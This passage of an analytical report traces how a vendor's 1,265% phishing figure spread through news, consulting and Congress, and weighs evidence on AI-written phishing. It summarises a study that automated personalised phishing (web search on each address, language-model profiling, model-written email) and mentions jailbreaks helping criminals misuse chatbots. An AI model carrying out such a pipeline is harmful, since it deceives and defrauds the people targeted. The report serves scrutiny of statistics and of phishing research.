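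KnowBe4's figure is a share of campaigns, so a campaign of fifty emails counts as much as one of fifty thousand. "Some sort of use" is also an easy criterion to meet. The Register's account mentions AI that gathers information about targets as well as AI that writes to them. Retellings have tended to use stronger wording. The headline of KnowBe4 (2026), the company's own press release, calls the attacks "AI driven", and *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of the use of language models to write phishing messages, gives an earlier KnowBe4 figure as 82% of phishing emails incorporating such models.

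Hoxhunt's data are evidence against the claim that AI drove SlashNext's count in 2023. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X* reports that AI-generated phishing made up 1% to 4% of the attacks in Hoxhunt's network "for several years" before December 2025. A large part of phishing probably involved AI by 2026, but that does not show that AI drove the 2023 count.

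In mid-2023, AI had written only about a tenth of the BEC emails in Barracuda's data, which consists of emails that a security product caught. This counts against one possible defense of SlashNext's explanation, that filters were stopping the AI-written emails before Hoxhunt's users saw them. Baker and Cartier suggest something like this defense when they write of a "dozens-fold" increase since ChatGPT in malicious messages reaching filters.

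The number of phishing sites has not risen in step with the spread of AI either. In June 2026 APWG counted 425,808 sites, the most in any month since April 2023 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*). That was fewer than in any month of the quarter when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Vendors continue to report steep rises in phishing and to connect them with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* reports that Cofense, another email security company, caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024. That is an increase from about 2,100 emails a day to 4,500. Cofense said AI was helping criminals work faster and at larger scale. If KnowBe4's shares of 80% and 84% applied to Cofense's emails, phishing without AI would also have grown by more than three quarters, so something else must have been raising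 the count as well.

Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress saw 1,380% more "device-code" phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. In this technique, the victim enters a code from the attacker on a real Microsoft login page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. Huntress linked much of the rise to subscription services that sell criminals ready-made kits, some with AI built in. The figure covers one technique and hundreds of incidents, and such a narrow category can grow quickly when a new kit goes on sale.

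### Whether AI makes phishing more persuasive

AI could make phishing more dangerous without increasing the number of emails, if it made each one more convincing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 7,700 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Some received a generic email and others a personalised one. To personalise the emails automatically, the researchers searched the web for each person's email address, used language models to turn the first five results into a short profile, and used another model to write an email to fit it. For comparison, a researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 people by hand, taking seven minutes on each.

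| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI brought no advantage in the generic emails, the kind criminals send in bulk. Personalisation made emails more effective, but a person was still more than twice as good at it as AI. The AI-personalised emails cost about three cents each and drew 330 clicks, while those personalised by hand took nearly twelve hours of work and drew 24.

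The gap between 3.7% and 10.0% probably overstates the effect of personalisation. Only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among employees who had public information but received generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. The university had also warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, which presumably lowered all the rates.

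Smaller experiments suggest that language models have become better at phishing since SlashNext's report. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), with 112 participants, emails written by GPT drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, while emails that people designed using a set of psychological rules drew 69% to 79%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), with 101 participants, fully automated emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

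## How the figure spread in the press, consulting and Congress

SlashNext's figure compares one quarter with another, but most retellings present it as the rise in phishing since ChatGPT. Journalists who did so were repeating the headline of the company's press release, which announced an increase "since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022" and called it a sign of "a new era of cybercrime fueled by generative AI" (SlashNext, 2023). The release's list of findings used the plainer "since Q4 2022".

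### The first weeks

On the day of the release, 30 October 2023, Security Today's *Report Shows 1,265 Percent Increase in Phishing Emails Since ChatGPT Launch* (2023) and Security Magazine's *Report shows 1265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT launched* (2023) reprinted the release's opening almost word for word. Both headlines used ChatGPT's launch as a starting date without saying it caused the increase. The same morning, SiliconANGLE wrote "phishing emails" in its headline but "phishing attacks" in its first sentence. "Attacks" can also cover text messages and fake websites, and later retellings mostly use that word.

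Harr cautioned in the release that there had been debate about AI's influence on cybercrime and that SlashNext did not want to exaggerate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Links ChatGPT to 1265% Rise in Phishing Emails* left out the debate but kept the remark about exaggeration. It also made clear that Harr was the one attributing the rise to generative AI.

Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* kept the mention of the debate but dropped the remark about exaggeration. Its full headline claimed that ChatGPT "led to" the jump, but the article itself was milder, quoting SlashNext's researchers as writing that chatbots and jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) "contributed to the increase". It also quoted their claim that cybercriminals were "some of the most common users" of such chatbots, which is hard to believe of a product that, by their own account, had more than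 100 million users.

Mika Aalto, chief executive of the training company Hoxhunt, was the only outside expert to comment on the findings in either article. He talked about how fast the threat was changing and did not question the number.

The New Jersey Business & Industry Association wrote in *State of Phishing Report Shows AI Fueling Dramatic Rise in Cybercrime* that AI programs "have led to" a sharp increase in phishing attacks. The article gave the period as the 12 months since ChatGPT's launch, but only 11 months had passed, and SlashNext's data covered 10 of them.

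BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch* wrongly presented the 1,265% increase as the finding of "a new survey of over 300 cybersecurity professionals". SlashNext did run such a survey, but the percentage came from detections by its products. Readers would have thought that several hundred people in different companies had noticed the same surge, which would have been broader evidence than one vendor's count.

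A week after the release, Sjouwerman (2023) wrote in *New State of Phishing Report 2023*, a post on KnowBe4's blog, that SlashNext's findings suggested "a significant correlation" between AI tools and phishing. That is more cautious than "led to", but still too strong in the statistical sense. A correlation needs a series of paired measurements, such as monthly phishing volumes and monthly chatbot use, and SlashNext had published one percentage and pointed to one event.

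Sjouwerman also turned shares into increases. SlashNext had reported that 68% of phishing emails were text-based BEC and that 39% of mobile attacks were phishing by text message. The post's subheadings presented these figures as "Business Email Compromise (BEC) Increases by 68%" and "The 39% Rise of Smishing". The survey had found that 77% of cybersecurity professionals had been targets, but Sjouwerman wrote that such professionals make up 77% of all targets. Harr had promised not to overstate the danger, yet Sjouwerman presented Harr as stressing that it was "not to be underestimated".

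Two news sites also misread the average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. Decrypt took it as the level in late 2022, when the rise began, and IT-Online, a South African site, repeated the mistake in an article about an analysis by the website Stocklytics. A 1,265% rise from that level would have brought the total to about 423,000 a day by the autumn of 2023, and SlashNext reported no such number. The IT-Online article also said that "some firms" had seen rises as high as 1,265%, although that figure came from SlashNext alone.

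CNBC took the story to a wider audience on 28 November 2023. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), an academic study of how to prevent chatbot-written scams, lists the CNBC story in its references, accessed on 6 December, with a headline saying that AI like ChatGPT "is creating huge increase in malicious phishing emails". It also cites an article whose title begins like Infosecurity Magazine's. The figure had therefore moved from a press release, through the news, into the research literature in less than six weeks.

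TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are exploiting AI tools like ChatGPT*, which drew on CNBC's interviews, began by suggesting that a spike in suspicious emails "might be partly due to" ChatGPT. It introduced the 1,265% figure with "it's claimed", but ended by telling individual users to be more alert to phishing "because it has gone up". SlashNext's data came from organisations with at least 500 users, so it could not show what was arriving in private inboxes.

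Osterman Research was an exception in these weeks because it asked, in a note published on 15 November, how many emails SlashNext had examined. It also mentioned that readers had to register with SlashNext to get the report's 25 pages of content.

### Analysts and consultants in 2024

SlashNext was still using the figure in May 2024, seven months after the measurements behind it had ended. In a product announcement on 1 May, SlashNext (2024) wrote that its team "has observed a 1,265% increase" since ChatGPT's launch. It gave no end date, so the rise seemed to run up to the present. The company also described growing volumes of spam and "graymail" (unwanted but legitimate email, such as newsletters) as a by-product of criminals' use of generative AI.

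In the announcement, SlashNext also said it protected over eight million "mailboxes, endpoints and APIs". (Endpoints are devices such as laptops and phones, and APIs are connections between programs.) SlashNext did not say how many of these were mailboxes or what the total had been in 2022, so readers still could not tell how much of the rise came from new customers.

Three weeks later SlashNext put the rise since ChatGPT's launch at 4,151%. BetaNews' *Malicious emails increase over 300 percent* reported this and added that credential phishing had grown 217% "in the same period", but SlashNext's 217% covered only the latest six months. Growth of 217% since November 2022 would have contradicted the 967% that the company had reported for a shorter period.

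The threat intelligence company Recorded Future gave the most careful retelling, and also one of the most inconsistent. *Security Challenges Rise as QR Code and AI-Generated Phishing Proliferate*, which it published on 18 July 2024, states in its key findings that SlashNext had "correlated" the increase with the release of language models. Later, it states that the correlation "requires more data to indicate a causal link" between generative AI and the volume of phishing. It adds that Recorded Future had not seen wide-scale use of generative AI in phishing campaigns between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024.

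Both admissions come on the seventh page, in a section headed "Generative AI Likely Behind Spike in Phishing Attacks". Someone who read only the summary and key findings would have seen the 1,265% figure twice and neither admission. To support the heading, the analysts cited a survey by Abnormal Security in which 80% of 300 security staff confirmed or strongly suspected that their organisations had received AI-written phishing emails. They also cited reports from Microsoft and OpenAI that state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Iran had used language models in their operations. This is decent evidence that attackers were using AI, but weak evidence of a spike in the number of emails they sent.

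On 14 November 2024 the consulting firm McKinsey published *The cybersecurity provider’s next opportunity*, an article for companies that sell security products. In a passage about AI-based attacks, McKinsey wrote that phishing attacks "have risen by 1,265 percent" since generative AI platforms began to spread in 2022, and in the next sentence it referred to "an unprecedented new wave of attacks". The passage did not name SlashNext or indicate that the number described one vendor's customers. McKinsey attached numbered notes to several other statistics in the article but not to this one.

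A chart from the same article, which McKinsey also published separately as *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity’s new hook*, shows a much smaller increase. Detected phishing sites rose 138% from 2022 to 2023, again "since ChatGPT launched". The two percentages need not conflict, because the chart counts websites and compares whole calendar years, while SlashNext counted emails and probably compared single quarters. If both increases held for the same group of victims, emails per site would have grown nearly sixfold (13.65 divided by 2.38).

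The 138% figure also has problems. McKinsey's chart rises from about 2 million sites in 2022 to nearly 5 million in 2023. The 2023 number is close to APWG's total for that year, 4,987,809, which is the sum of its four quarterly counts. But APWG had counted 4.7 million in 2022, so its total rose by only about 6%. McKinsey credits the security company Proofpoint's 2023 *State of the Phish* report, an odd source for a total that covers all of that year. The chart may join two series that count sites differently, which would produce a jump in 2023 regardless of any change in phishing.

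### The 1,200% version

By 2025 politicians and international organisations were using a rounded version of the figure. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, used it on 12 June 2025 to open a hearing on AI and cybersecurity held by the House subcommittee he chaired. The prepared text is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Adversaries Increasingly Weaponize AI* (2025). The World Economic Forum put a similar number in the title of a short video, *Phishing attacks are up 1,200%. AI is both the cause and solution*, and McKinsey used it again in *Strengthening cybersecurity this National Slam the Scam Day*, a page that links to the 2024 article. Neither the video nor the McKinsey page is dated.

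| Who | Rise in phishing attacks | Since when | What the wording implies about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbarino, for the House Committee on Homeland Security | "nearly 1,200%" | "the rise of generative AI in late 2022" | Follows a sentence on adversaries using AI as a weapon |
| World Economic Forum | 1,200% | Not stated | AI is "the cause" |
| McKinsey, later page | "reportedly" 1,200% | 2022 | AI "has increased the scale and sophistication of scams" |

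None of them names a source for the number. The size and starting date of the increase suggest it came from SlashNext, and BetaNews had already rounded the original to "over 1,200 percent", but this isn't proof. "Nearly 1,200%" is an odd way to round 1,265%, which is above 1,200%. Garbarino's staff may have worked from a text that already gave 1,200%, or from another source.

If Garbarino's number came from SlashNext, it was now being used to imply much slower growth. SlashNext reported a 1,265% rise over three quarters, which means that volume multiplied by about 2.4 each quarter. Garbarino's listeners would have understood a thirteenfold rise over the two and a half years to June 2025, or about 29% a quarter.

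In September 2024 the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA (2024) based its discussion of phishing levels on other counts, including APWG's, rather than on SlashNext's figure, and concluded that "a decline in phishing was ongoing from 2023 to 2024". It also cited the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers had got in through phishing in 22% of the intrusions it investigated in 2022 and 17% in 2023. That share could have fallen because break-ins by other routes became more common, so it doesn't measure email volume either. ENISA acknowledged that its sources did not all agree. Although it concluded that phishing was declining, it also wrote that generative AI was helping criminals tailor their messages.

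### From more phishing to more AI phishing

SlashNext counted all phishing emails, whether or not AI had written them. Some retellings treated that count as a measure of AI use. Bank of Oklahoma's *AI a double edged sword*, an article for the bank's customers, said the use of AI in fraud had been growing fast and cited as evidence a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing emails. It credited SlashNext correctly, but a customer would naturally take the number to mean that AI fraud had grown fourteenfold.

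The security company Vectra AI made that meaning explicit. Its *AI phishing explained* gives the share of phishing emails with AI-written material as 82.6%, "representing a 1,265% surge in AI-linked attacks since 2023". The sentence begins by citing KnowBe4's 2025 report on phishing trends, so it appears to credit KnowBe4 with both numbers. KnowBe4 did publish an estimate of the AI-written share, but the 1,265% matches SlashNext's figure, and KnowBe4's own blog had credited it to SlashNext in 2023.

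The sentence also says that a share of 82.6% "represents" a 1,265% increase, which can't be checked without the earlier share and the change in the total. If the total had stayed the same, the earlier share would have been about 6% (82.6 divided by 13.65), but Vectra AI doesn't give an earlier share. The sentence also counts the increase from 2023, which leaves out SlashNext's actual baseline.

The page treats another statistic similarly. It contrasts a 54% click rate for AI phishing with 12% for "traditional" phishing and credits a company called Brightside AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* reported the same two rates from an experiment with 101 participants, in which emails by human experts also reached 54%. Leaving out the human experts makes AI appear to have a 4.5-fold advantage.

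### Why the figure travelled

The figure is so precise that it sounds carefully measured, whereas "about fourteen times" would have led readers to ask what the baseline was. Most readers also recognize "since ChatGPT" more easily than "since the fourth quarter of 2022", and the phrase suggests a cause as well as a starting date.

The press release made the story easy to write because it supplied a headline, a list of findings and a quotation from the chief executive. Two trade publications did little more than reprint it. Checking the claim was harder because the full report required registration. Sjouwerman sent readers who wanted "the full story" to Security Today, whose article was nearly a copy of the release.

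Many of those who repeated the figure also had something to sell to people worried about phishing. KnowBe4 sells training, Vectra AI sells threat detection, and McKinsey was advising the security industry on what it called a $2 trillion opportunity. They may have believed the number, but it suited their argument, which probably gave them less reason to look for the source.

These explanations don't quite account for why SlashNext's later figure, 4,151%, didn't replace the first. It was just as precise, used the same familiar date and had its own press release, yet Recorded Future and McKinsey both used the older, smaller number after SlashNext had published the new one. Being first probably helped the 1,265%, since by May 2024 it had been circulating for half a year and anyone searching for a statistic on AI and phishing was likely to find it. McKinsey may well have taken it from someone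 else's retelling, since it would presumably have preferred the larger, more recent figure if it had gone back to SlashNext.
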